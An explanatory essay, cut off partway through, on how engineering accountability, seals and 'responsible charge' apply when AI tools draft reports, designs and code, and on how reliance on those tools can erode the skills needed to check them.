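# Deskilling and human oversight of AI tools in professional engineering: accountability, audit trails and equity

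## How engineering work is checked, signed and now partly done by AI

Engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft reports, write software, run simulations and propose designs, while a named person remains accountable for the result. This requires human oversight, which means someone must monitor the AI system, check its output, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Using AI this way also exposes engineers to deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or judge work unaided because a tool does it. Deskilling weakens oversight because an engineer who can no longer judge a calculation cannot usefully check it.

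The public cannot judge a bridge or a boiler, so the law or a professional body holds a qualified individual responsible for the work. In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, who put a personal stamp, called a seal, on drawings and reports. The seal certifies that the engineer personally directed and controlled the work from start to finish, which US licensing rules call responsible charge. Most states exempt from licensing engineers employed by manufacturers to design products, so many mechanical and electrical engineers never hold a licence. The seal matters most for buildings, bridges and waterworks.

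### From brief to construction

For example, when a structural engineering firm designs a two-storey clinic in an American town, the architect's brief gives it the room layout, the spans, the soil report and a budget. One licensed engineer at the firm becomes the engineer of record, whose seal will go on the structural drawings. A junior colleague, often a graduate still working towards a licence, does much of the calculating. The junior takes the loads from published standards (the building's own weight, people and equipment, snow, wind, earthquakes), traces them down through floors, beams and columns to the foundations, and chooses members strong and stiff enough to carry them. This work is also training, because the usual route to a US licence includes about four years of experience as well as an accredited degree and two examinations.

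Engineers use finite element analysis to calculate anything beyond a simple frame. The engineer divides the structure into many small elements that join at points called nodes. A formula for each element relates the forces at its nodes to their movements. The software combines these formulas into one large system of equations, Ku = f, where f lists the loads, u the unknown movements and K the stiffness of the whole structure. It solves for u and uses the result to calculate the stresses. The algebra is dependable, and most errors come from what the engineer tells the software about the structure. For example, a 10-metre floor beam under a load of 12 kilonewtons per metre has a bending moment at midspan of wL²/8, or 150 kilonewton-metres, if its ends can rotate freely. If somebody clamps the ends in the model by mistake, the midspan moment drops to wL²/24, or 50 kilonewton-metres. The software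 solves either version without a warning. Both versions also pass a check that the forces balance, because the supports push up with the same total of 120 kilonewtons. An engineer who knows the first formula by heart will see that 50 is far too low for a beam on simple bolted supports, but one who doesn't has only the software's coloured plot to judge by.

A second engineer at the firm then checks the calculations and drawings. This check can range from spot checks to a fresh calculation by another method. The engineer of record resolves the checker's comments and seals the drawings, which go to the town's building department. A plans examiner there compares them with the building code and issues a permit, but seldom repeats the whole analysis. The steel fabricator then prepares shop drawings detailing every piece and connection, and the engineer reviews those too. Inspectors check the welds,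 bolts and concrete on site.

The state licensing board plays no part in any of this. It acts afterwards, usually on a complaint, and can investigate, hold a hearing, and reprimand, fine or suspend an engineer or revoke the licence. The courts handle compensation. The best-known American case is the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two suspended walkways fell in 1981 and killed 114 people. In the shop drawings, two shorter sets of hanger rods had replaced the long continuous ones, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Several people looked at this detail, but nobody calculated the load on it, and the engineers approved the drawings. Missouri's board later revoked the licences of the two engineers it held responsible.

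### Canada, the United Kingdom and software

Canada has the licence and the seal too, but leaves regulation largely to the profession. In each province, a body with statutory powers, such as Professional Engineers Ontario, admits and disciplines engineers. British Columbia's regulator also requires a second engineer to carry out and document an independent review of a structural design before it goes out for construction.

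The United Kingdom regulates who may practise engineering less strictly, but its approval rules for some buildings are stricter. Anyone may practise as an engineer except in a few fields, such as reservoir safety. The law protects the title of Chartered Engineer, which professional institutions award under the Engineering Council, but not the work itself. An engineer expelled by their institution can therefore, in principle, keep designing. Building control bodies check designs and site work against the building regulations. For tall residential blocks in England, the Building Safety Act 2022, which Parliament passed after the Grenfell Tower fire, also bars construction until a national regulator has approved the design.

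Practice varies elsewhere in Europe, but the principle is much the same. Engineers in many European countries have authority to certify or approve work within their competence. The *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, from Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, treats that responsibility as personal and impossible to delegate to a tool.

Software engineering mostly does without licences and seals. The organisation that runs the US engineering licensing examinations once offered one in software engineering, but dropped it in 2019 because so few people sat it. Software teams rely on code review and tests instead. A developer submits a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits with a description. Automated tests run on it, another developer reads it and approves it or asks for changes, and the team merges it into the product. If a fault gets through,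 the team can often withdraw the change within minutes, which isn't possible with a concrete foundation. The company is accountable for the product. The reviewer's approval is logged, but the reviewer doesn't need a licence to give it. Aircraft and medical software are exceptions, with their own regulators and certification standards.

### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until the function predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge collection of documents. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions. To reply, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

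That procedure does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. Longo, Shannon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101*, a guide for Ontario's engineers, that the false or invented statements such models sometimes produce are hard to spot without subject expertise because the writing is so convincing. According to a case study published by Engineers Europe, teachers at Dublin City University noticed in 2024 that their undergraduates, none of them engineers, at first had trouble telling good AI-written text from bad, but improved through close reading and discussion. That is a classroom anecdote about an older model, but it suggests that people can learn to judge such text.

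An AI agent runs a language model in a loop. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that connect a model to memory, planning and software tools. Such a system breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls a specialised program for each, evaluates the result and adjusts its next step. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) distinguishes tools from agents by who carries out the task. A compiler or an autocomplete function helps a person do a task, whereas an agent is given an intention, carries out the steps and returns a candidate result.

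For the clinic, an engineer might ask an agent to size the floor beams. The agent would write the input file for the finite element program, run it, read the stresses, swap in lighter or heavier sections and rerun the program until every beam passed. One line in that file sets whether the beam's ends are fixed or free. A junior engineer used to type that line and could explain it, but now the engineer of record may see only a table of beams that pass.

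### What the systems do in 2026

Engineers probably use AI most often for routine document work. Engineers Europe lists drafting reports, structuring inspection records, summarising analysis results and finding information in large volumes of technical documents. Longo and colleagues (April 2026) add note-taking in project meetings, and tell engineers to keep proofreading the minutes because AI tends to get subtle technical terms wrong.

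Design software is changing as well. The same Ontario guide points engineers to products that turn a written description into a 3D model, design assistants, and programs that review drawings. Agents that run simulations are the next step. In October 2026 Cunha and colleagues wrote that agents may support automated simulation campaigns, optimise a part's shape and search through large families of designs. Their wording suggests that these uses are more promising than established, but an AI system has already designed a foundation for a floating wind turbine.

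In software, agents already do production work on a large scale. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google paired agents with developers to complete a complex code migration (moving existing software onto a new technical base) six times faster than it could have a year earlier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that the team building it holds that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the product. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, a pace human reviewers could hardly match.

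Authorities that approve engineering work can also use AI. Longo and colleagues imagine a municipality that uses it to sort building-permit applications. If the system wrongly refuses a permit, the developer loses time and money, and if it misses a safety defect, future occupants are at risk. The vendor, the municipality or the individual examiner could each be held accountable. Longo and colleagues describe a remedy in which the system's decisions are treated as recommendations, which a human carefully reviews before approving. This keeps accountability clear but limits how much a town can automate, and it depends heavily on how careful the review is.

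### How much of the work

Firms that design buildings and machines have produced few good figures on their use of AI. According to an industry contributor to Cunha and colleagues, industrial use of generative AI is still concentrated in text, images and code, and many deployments are at an early stage. There are figures for software, but they measure different things.

Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, all of it subject to review by human developers, The Decoder reports. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* puts the share at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, at 65% or more. It also reports that some teams at Meta had an internal target for 65% of their engineers to write more than three-quarters of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026.

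The figures from a broader sample are much less dramatic. Developers surveyed by the analytics company DX estimated that AI had generated 27.4% of their code without major human rewriting in the first quarter of 2026. By June the share had risen steeply, according to the title of DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (a PR is a pull request). These estimates are self-reported, and DX concedes that developers may overstate their AI use where it counts towards a performance review, an incentive that targets like Meta's create.

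None of these percentages measures how much humans still guide the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved, and that the work as a whole has not sped up significantly. So AI can write most of a company's new code while people stay involved in the process.

Human review may be lighter outside the large companies. Amplifying, a site that tracks AI agents on the code-hosting service GitHub, examined 268 pull requests that agents had submitted and more substantial public projects had merged. It found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them. The sample is small, and the site's index is still a preview. GitHub also shows only recorded reviews, so a change that a maintainer read and merged without comment could appear unreviewed.

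The amount of material per person is growing too. The research group Epoch AI studied merged changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change alone and without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor's output came to more than 24 hours of such work. These figures are AI estimates of output and don't measure quality. All of this output still has to be reviewed. Boonstra, a Google engineer, reports in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026) that the bottleneck on her team has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

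### The problem for the rules

All these ways of vouching for engineering work depend on a human who can judge it. Engineers Europe says engineers should approve only what they understand well enough to justify from engineering principles, evidence and standards. Its controls get stricter as the stakes rise, from a basic read-through for tidied prose to formal verification and independent review for anything that influences a design decision or a sign-off, and all of them need a competent person. AI moves the engineer from author to supervisor. Alenezi cites an old finding from human-factors research that automating routine work raises the skill its supervisor needs, because the supervisor has to step in when the automation fails in an unfamiliar way. But engineers have traditionally built that skill by doing the routine work, so if AI tools take over that work, fewer engineers may be able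 to make the judgements the rules require.

Efforts to manage the use of AI in engineering draw on five ideas. Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for the work, but it is unclear what a signature is worth when an AI system did most of that work. Deskilling covers both skill decay, in which experienced engineers lose abilities they don't use, and failed skill formation, in which newcomers never acquire them. Oversight works only if the person doing it can detect errors and has the time and authority to act on them. Audit trails and review help outsiders catch what the signer missed. An audit trail lets them reconstruct how the work was produced, and a review is a check by people who had no part in producing it. Equity concerns who gains from the tools and who bears the risk, both among engineers and firms with different resources and among the people who live with what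 they build.

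## Accountability: what an engineer's signature on AI-produced work means

The engineer of record's seal on the clinic's drawings combines four things that can also exist separately. Accountability means having to explain the work to a client, a licensing board or a court, and taking the consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. Responsibility, in the narrow sense, means having done or directed the work. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or a penalty, and it often falls on the firm. Authorship belongs to whoever worked out the content and wrote it down.

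Engineers have always sealed work that other people did. When a junior engineer sized the clinic's beams, the engineer of record had set the task and could ask why the beam ends were free to rotate. If an AI agent sizes the beams instead, the engineer of record is as accountable as before and the firm still pays if one fails, but perhaps nobody directed the work closely.

US rules require a signer to do more than accept blame. The State of Minnesota expects the signer's own "professional skill and judgment" to be "embodied in the document", and makes the signer responsible for its accuracy and adequacy. An engineer can assume responsibility for an AI draft by signing it, but putting skill and judgement into it takes work beforehand. Similarly, according to *Signing and Sealing Documents* from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body for licensed US engineers,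 a seal signifies that the engineer prepared the work or directly controlled or supervised it, believes it meets customary standards, and considers it fit for the code official to review. A careful check can justify the belief that the work meets those standards, but it can't change who controlled the work during its preparation.

### Responsible charge

NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* gives the fullest definition of the term. It starts from the model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the council of US licensing boards. That law defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. NSPE adds that the engineer must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally, or direct and have authority over the people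 who make them. Reviewing drawings or documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design and development, does not count as responsible charge.

NSPE's view is influential, but state law determines who may seal what, and some of that law is more concrete. Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge*, engineers show supervision and control by establishing the method and the quality controls, communicating with clients, reviewing designs and calculations, correcting errors and making changes. An engineer who works with an AI agent could do all of those things.

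NSPE lets an engineer delegate decisions to "others", evidently meaning people, and it is less clear whether an agent can be one of them. If an agent swaps a light beam for a heavier one, the engineer has either delegated that decision to the agent or must make it personally. NSPE's ethics board has since compared AI to an engineering intern, which suggests that delegation is acceptable with enough direction.

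NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, an older case, shows how strictly the board can apply the rule. A public agency had decided how to repair each stretch of its underground utility lines and hired a consulting firm to draw the plans. The agency then asked the firm's engineer, who was qualified to design such repairs and had reviewed the drawings, to seal them. The board said that sealing them would be unethical because the agency had made the engineering decisions and hadn't handed over the data on the condition of the lines. An engineer who receives an AI agent's finished drawings without the inputs behind them is in much the same position, except that the agency, unlike an AI agent, had engineers who could seal the work.

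### The report and the drawings in Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on real or hypothetical cases to guide the profession. Its main opinion on AI is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2). In this case, Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, has two jobs for Client W. One is a report on an organic compound that has become a contaminant of concern, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer has monitored for over a year. The other is a set of plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A is technically strong but not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired.

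Engineer A enters the client's information into open-source AI software and gets a draft report after a few more prompts. Engineer A then checks the draft thoroughly, comparing the key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases online to make sure the text isn't copied, and rewords some passages. Engineer A sends the client the report marked as a draft, but sealed, and with no mention of AI.

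Engineer A gives the drawings much less attention. The engineer uses a newly released AI drafting tool they have never tried, looks over the plans briefly and adjusts some details to suit the site. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people wrote it, but finds that the drawings have misaligned dimensions and lack key safety features required by local regulations.

The board reached three conclusions:

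- Using AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out the technical citations the report needed.
- Using AI for the drawings was not unethical in itself. Failing to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the drawings was.
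- Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it.

The board's discussion and conclusion disagree on the third question, so an engineer deciding whether to tell a client about AI use can find support for either answer. In the discussion, the board writes that AI "fundamentally shaped" the report and the drawings, "warranting disclosure" under the section of NSPE's code that requires engineers to give credit where it is due. In the conclusion, it treats AI like any other design software and finds no obligation to disclose, although it recommends that engineers consider disclosure when AI plays a significant part. The section cited in the discussion imposes a duty, so if it applies to AI, disclosure is mandatory, even if the board used "warranting" loosely to mean "advisable."

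Disclosure matters for safety as well as courtesy. The client caught the missing safety features, and a client who knows that a new tool drew the plans has a reason to check them more closely. Engineers and Geoscientists BC, British Columbia's regulator, sets no explicit disclosure rule either in its advisory *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024). It does require engineers to assess and document the risks of using AI in their work, and it asks them to consider sharing those risks with the client.

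The board's treatment of the report also fits poorly with NSPE's own definition. Engineer A reviewed the report after the AI had drafted it, yet the board found that it stayed under Engineer A's direction and control. The best explanation is that Engineer A had monitored the site, gathered the material and steered the prompts well before the draft existed. This fits the board's advice for the future, which is that the engineer should, as with an intern, set guidelines and constraints for the solution at the start, then challenge and understand the AI's output before accepting it.

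The board reasoned that uploading the client's data to an open-source interface was "tantamount" to making it public. That isn't quite right, because open source describes the licence of a program's code, and a firm can run such a program on its own computers without sending data anywhere. The risk depends on where the data goes. The British Columbia regulator describes this risk more exactly. A third party may control the tool, gain access to confidential information and use it to train a model that other people then query.

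### Older cases on computers and judgement

The board first considered computer-aided drafting and design (CADD) in 1990, in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use of CADD System*. It said that an engineer could seal drawings made with such a system, either by the engineer or by others under the engineer's direction, provided that the engineer had checked and reviewed the plans "in some detail".

The board had to soften an earlier opinion to get there. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had no time to check plans in detail but sealed them because he trusted the people he had hired. The board called this unethical, and read "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to perform every task behind a drawing before sealing it. Many engineers objected that nobody worked that way. In 1990 the board agreed that the code must not impose an "impossible or idealistic standard"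 and should reflect prevailing practice. It dropped the demand that the engineer prepare the plans personally, but still required a detailed review.

If ethics follows prevailing practice, and firms come to treat a quick look at AI output as normal, that reasoning could lower the standard again. The board did warn in 1990 that engineers might be tempted to accept a solution they had neither prepared nor fully understood, because the system had served them well before.

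Case 98-3, NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), is about competence. A chemical engineer who had never designed a building or a road received an advertisement for a disc that promised to design and price any construction project. To design a highway, the buyer would "point to the 'Highways' window and click". The engineer ordered the disc and began offering design and construction services. The board found this unethical and compared it to buying a certificate from a diploma mill, because by ordering the disc the engineer was in effect certifying his own competence. It wrote that technology must never replace engineering judgement.

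When the board distinguished the two cases, it said that Engineer A in Case 24-2 was competent in the field. So being able to do the work does not excuse a failure to check it. The chemical engineer presumably couldn't have checked the work adequately however hard he tried, because he wouldn't have known what to look for. AI makes it easier both to skip the checking and to take on work outside one's competence. The disc held only a library of standard designs, whereas a language model will produce a plausible calculation in almost any discipline.

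### Checking the output or being able to reproduce it

US licensing boards began to write rules for AI in 2025, when NCEES adopted a position statement. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reprints it in full. Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility, must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must perform "independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability" before anyone implements the output. The statement also says that results should be verifiable, with documented methods, data sources and assumptions, and asks NCEES member boards to write their own specific rules. Idaho's board sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026 with a letter explaining that the statement was not part of Idaho law.

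North Carolina had already gone further. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), approved that July, the state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors says a licensee who uses AI shall exercise direct control, oversee all the data that goes in, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Licensees should supervise work in progress as well as the final product, feed the AI only data they have verified, and keep detailed records. (Newfoundland's regulator and a standard for surveyors also deal with records.)

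The difference matters for deskilling. NCEES asks for competence, but its main safeguard is a check on the output. North Carolina adds a test of the engineer. Suppose an engineer has forgotten how to calculate the moment in a simple beam, and a second program confirms the agent's answer. Someone could argue that this meets NCEES's demand for an independent check, but the engineer would fail North Carolina's test even if the answer is right.

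North Carolina's wording raises problems because a language model can give different text each time it runs, so "reproducing the output" can hardly mean matching it word for word. It is more sensible to ask whether the engineer could reach the same engineering result by conventional means. The Engineers and Geoscientists BC advisory includes almost exactly that question in a list for assessing risk, and Ontario's regulator has adopted the advisory as a guideline. Conventional means would include ordinary software, since solving ten thousand simultaneous equations by hand is impractical.

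A deeper objection to North Carolina's test is that checking a design can be far easier than finding it. An engineer may be able to confirm within hours that an unusual roof truss is strong, stiff and buildable, but might never have thought of it. Read strictly, the test would bar engineers from using AI for the kind of search where it helps most. The board could reply that the engineer needs to reproduce only the analysis showing that the truss works. That reading would allow the search and still protect against lost skill, but the guideline doesn't make this distinction.

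British Columbia's strictest rule has a similar problem. On projects with safety or environmental risks, the province's regulator tells engineers not to rely on AI output without understanding the "underlying processes and reasoning" that led to it. Taken literally, the rule would keep language models out of all structural design, because nobody can trace how a model produced a particular sentence. An engineer can meet the rule if "reasoning" means the engineering argument, from loads to forces to member sizes.

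APEGA, Alberta's regulator, takes the most relaxed view. In its *Practice Notices*, it tells licensed professionals to treat AI results like results from software, calculators or lookup tables, by confirming that they are accurate and appropriate. Professionals must still validate the finished work and authenticate it, which is Canada's equivalent of sealing. This approach is simple, but a calculator returns the same answer every time and doesn't invent its inputs, so an engineer who checks an AI system only as often as a calculator will check it too little.

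### An agent that screens thousands of designs

Suppose the clinic's engineer asks an agent to find a cheaper floor. Overnight the agent generates 5,000 layouts, rejects most of them and presents ten in the morning. The engineer can easily carry out NCEES's independent checks on ten layouts, and an ordinary calculation will reveal an undersized beam. But no check on those ten can reveal that the agent rejected a better layout, or that it never accounted for floor vibration. A flaw in the screening criteria can affect all ten layouts.

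Rejecting a layout is an engineering decision, and humans made almost none of these decisions directly. Oregon's list suggests that an engineer could still be in charge by establishing the method and the quality controls. In practice the engineer would write the criteria, test them on a few designs whose merits are already known, and examine a sample of the rejects. If 60 rejects chosen at random include no mistakes, the engineer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the rejections were wrong. (If 5% were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.) Up to about 250 layouts could still have been wrongly rejected, which is tolerable if the only loss is missing a slightly cheaper floor.

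Under North Carolina's test, the answer is clearer and depends on whether the engineer could reproduce the agent's result. The engineer could do so with an ordinary script if the agent screened the layouts using explicit formulas for strength, stiffness and cost, but not if it ranked them by a judgement that no formula captures. Under the guideline, the engineer is also expected to be involved while work is in progress, so an overnight run would need points at which the engineer can inspect it, change the criteria or stop it.

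### A 400-page calculation package

Suppose an agent delivers a 400-page calculation package for a larger building, and the engineer of record has one working day to review it. An eight-hour day allows 72 seconds a page. At five minutes a page, the review would take more than 33 hours. The chief engineer in Case 86-2 faced the same problem, but with staff he trusted instead of a program. Even after relaxing its view in 1990, the board would have required him to review the plans in some detail.

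Reading every page may not be the best use of an engineer's time. If a calculation wrongly treats a beam's ends as clamped, it could still agree with the pages around it. An engineer is more likely to find the error by recalculating the most heavily loaded members separately, with a simple formula or a second model. This also comes closest to what both NCEES and North Carolina ask for, an independent check by somebody who could have done the calculation.

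Under NSPE's definition, if the engineer first saw the project when the package arrived, no review would amount to responsible charge, however good it was. There are precedents for adopting finished work. *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance*, from the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), describes how North Carolina lets an engineer take over a sealed document when its original signer is unavailable. The successor either assumes responsible charge for the whole work or seals only the revisions. An engineer who adapts a standard design to a site must review its adequacy and code compliance and take responsibility for the adaptation. But a licensed engineer had already been in charge of the sealed document, while nobody has been in charge of the agent's package.

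The engineer can avoid this problem by getting involved earlier, setting the loads, support conditions and structural model before the agent starts and approving each stage before the next begins. The final review is then shorter because the engineer already knows the structure, but the earlier involvement uses up some of the time that the agent saved.

### The case for a signature, premise by premise

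All these rules assume that a human signature keeps human judgement in the work. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Someone must answer for engineering work that could harm the public.
2. Only a person can answer for it.
3. Whoever answers must be able to judge the work.
4. Having to sign makes that person judge it.

Few people would dispute that someone must answer for the work, but holding only one person accountable is a problem. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing. One is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems answerable for its failure. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Naming one engineer makes someone answerable, but it can also let everyone else avoid responsibility.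 Society needs answers from the firm that set the deadline and the supplier that built the tool, as well as from the engineer who signed.

Current AI systems can't be held accountable, because they have no licence to lose, no money to pay with and no way to take part in a hearing. Companies can be, at least in part, since people can sue them and regulators can fine them. In software, the company is usually the accountable party. NSPE insists on an individual on the grounds that professional services "must be performed by real persons", who then set the policies of their firms. A personal licence also gives engineers standing to refuse when an employer presses them for a quick signature. The claim that only a person can be held accountable therefore rules out current AI systems, but it doesn't show that an individual's signature is enough on its own.

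Engineers already rely on a great deal of work that they can't judge themselves. Few have read the source code of their finite element program, and a structural engineer depends on a geotechnical engineer's report about the soil. NSPE's code handles this by letting one engineer seal a whole project as long as the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment seal their own. An AI-written segment has no such engineer. Engineers also trust finite element programs because of their record of testing, and could come to rely on AI tools in the same way if the tools' errors were stable enough to measure. At present suppliers change models often, and small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, so a validation may not hold a few months later.

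The premise that signing makes people judge the work is the weakest of the four. Engineer A sealed drawings after only a brief look, and the Hyatt Regency's engineers approved the fatal shop drawings. The threat of losing a licence must have some effect, since it gives an engineer a motive to check, and experimenters have tested whether being held accountable makes people more careful. But checking also takes time, information and skill, and if the signer lacks those, the signature mainly determines whom to blame.

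### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into concluding that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident, and the designers had left out a water-level indicator. Even so, newspapers blamed human error, and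 a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Commentators have suggested that lost flying skill was a main reason the pilots of Air France Flight 447 failed to recover from a stall in 2009. The crash killed 228 people. Two of the three pilots had most of their experience in highly automated Airbuses. The certification rules made it hard to fault the machine, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, a failed handover is therefore treated as the pilot's failure.

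Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly and in the wrong order. The technicians could detect the malfunction only through patients' reports of pain, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry.

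Unlike pilots, engineers who sign AI output have days rather than seconds to act, and they can refuse to sign. Engineer A chose the tool, decided how carefully to check its output and could have caught the missing safety features, so blaming Engineer A is fair. The description fits better where an employer requires the tool, the fee is based on the tool's speed, and the reviewer gets 72 seconds a page. After a failure, investigators would find the error on page 212, where the engineer could have seen it. That would make it easy to blame the engineer, just as it was easy to blame the operators and pilots, and hard to blame anyone else.

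Elish studies how the press and the public assign blame, mostly in the United States, and says that she does not analyse legal liability. A few well-chosen accidents can't show how common the pattern is, but they give a reason to judge any signature rule by how much control it leaves the signer.

### Who pays: firms, suppliers and insurers

In practice, compensation usually comes from the design firm and its professional liability insurer. NSPE and the American societies of architects and engineering companies survey these insurers every year. In the 2025 survey, reported in NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025), insurers described firms as experimenting with AI, mainly in drafting, research and preliminary analysis. Most said their underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, were not yet using AI as a criterion but were starting to ask firms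 how they supervise and review AI-assisted work. The insurers expect the licensed professional to verify everything AI produces, as with an intern's work, and advise firms to set internal rules on AI use, approval and documentation.

The survey also identified a problem that does not directly involve AI. Experienced staff are scarce, so younger engineers are taking on demanding roles sooner, and insurers said that errors from insufficient oversight had become a common cause of losses large enough to reach policy limits. If AI removes the work that trains those engineers, insurers will be among the first to pay for the resulting errors.

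Early in 2026 the broker Ames & Gough polled 15 leading insurers of architects and engineers. *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026* (Araullo, 2026) reports that 80% of them saw design firms' adoption of AI as a potential disruptor, and 73% planned rate increases, mostly modest. The concern about AI reflects worry about the future more than recorded losses. Risk & Insurance's *A&E Professional Liability Market Faces Reckoning as Claim Severity Soars* (2026) attributes rising claim costs mainly to the cost of defending lawsuits, and reports that more insurers (93%) were concerned about litigation funding and generous court awards than about AI.

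Some insurers may be withdrawing cover for AI risks altogether. *The End of 'Silent AI'*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes insurers moving away from policies that covered AI risks without mentioning them. They are adding exclusions to cyber, technology and other business policies, each on its own terms, so a firm can suffer a loss that none of its policies covers. The evidence for design firms is thinner. Risk Specialty Group's *E and O Coverage and AI Design Work* (2026) reports that standard exclusion forms for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026 and that three insurers, Berkley, Hamilton and Philadelphia, had already excluded AI from certain professional liability products. This is a press release from a company that sells insurance advice to design firms, so the company has an interest in alarming them. If the report is right, an engineer could be fully accountable for an AI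 error while the firm has no insurance to compensate the people harmed.

Suppliers carry much less of the risk. Business software licences commonly cap the supplier's liability at a modest sum and leave the user to verify the results. British Columbia's regulator tells firms to know the contract or licence that governs an AI product, and suggests getting legal advice on whether it is compatible with their confidentiality duties. Small firms have little power to change those terms. A directive the European Union adopted in 2024 counts software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim from its maker without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover a design firm's own financial losses.

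The profession has also tried to extend its standards to the people who build the tools. NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. In February, Britain's Engineering Council (2026) and Royal Academy of Engineering added a fifth principle, on responsibility for the future of technology, society and the environment, to their ethical statement. Neither has much force against a software company whose developers need no licence and belong to no engineering institution.

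### Discipline so far

No engineering board appears to have disciplined anyone over the use of AI. Alberta's regulator says it would handle a complaint about AI like any other, and boards already punish engineers who lend out their seals. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* describes a case in the US Virgin Islands in which an engineer with no surveyor's licence testified that his only role in a set of land surveys was to allow the use of his seal. A student had made the seal on a computer, with the engineer's name misspelled, and it was in the template for every survey. A board wouldn't need a new rule to punish an engineer whose only role in an AI agent's work was to allow the use of their seal.

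Lawyers provide the nearest parallel. In August 2026 the US patent office published a public reprimand of a California patent attorney, which *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) identifies as the office's first disciplinary order over AI. He had given a court a chart on the meaning of a patent's claims that included AI-invented citations to the patent's official record. He had used one AI tool to draft the material and a second to review it, but the false citations remained (Kline, 2026, *In re Mitchell*). In a harsher case, a federal appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months over a brief containing AI inventions and over false statements about his use of AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals extended the suspension to the immigration courts in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026), although the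 lawyer argued that disclosure or verification requirements would have dealt with the risk.

In both cases the authorities held the signer accountable, but the prospect of this did not stop the error from reaching a court. Invented citations are unusually easy to expose, because an opponent or a judge can look them up the same day. A wrong support condition in a beam calculation may stay hidden until the floor carries its full load, and licensing boards mostly wait for complaints. So the absence of engineering cases is weak evidence that engineers are checking AI output well.

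## Deskilling: skills that fade and skills that never form

Engineers check AI output using skills they have so far built by doing the work themselves, and AI tools threaten those skills in two ways. The first is skill decay, in which a skill fades because a person no longer practises it. The clinic's engineer of record, who may last have worked out a beam by hand fifteen years ago, is at risk of this. The second is failed skill formation, in which a newcomer never acquires a skill because the tool did the work that would have taught it. This is the risk for the junior colleague, who may only ever have watched an agent work out a beam.

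*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines learners by subject rather than age, so an experienced professional who picks up an unfamiliar tool becomes a learner again.

### What looks like deskilling but isn't

An engineer who forgets how to draw by hand and learns 3D modelling has exchanged one skill for another. Whether that is a loss depends on what the job still requires.

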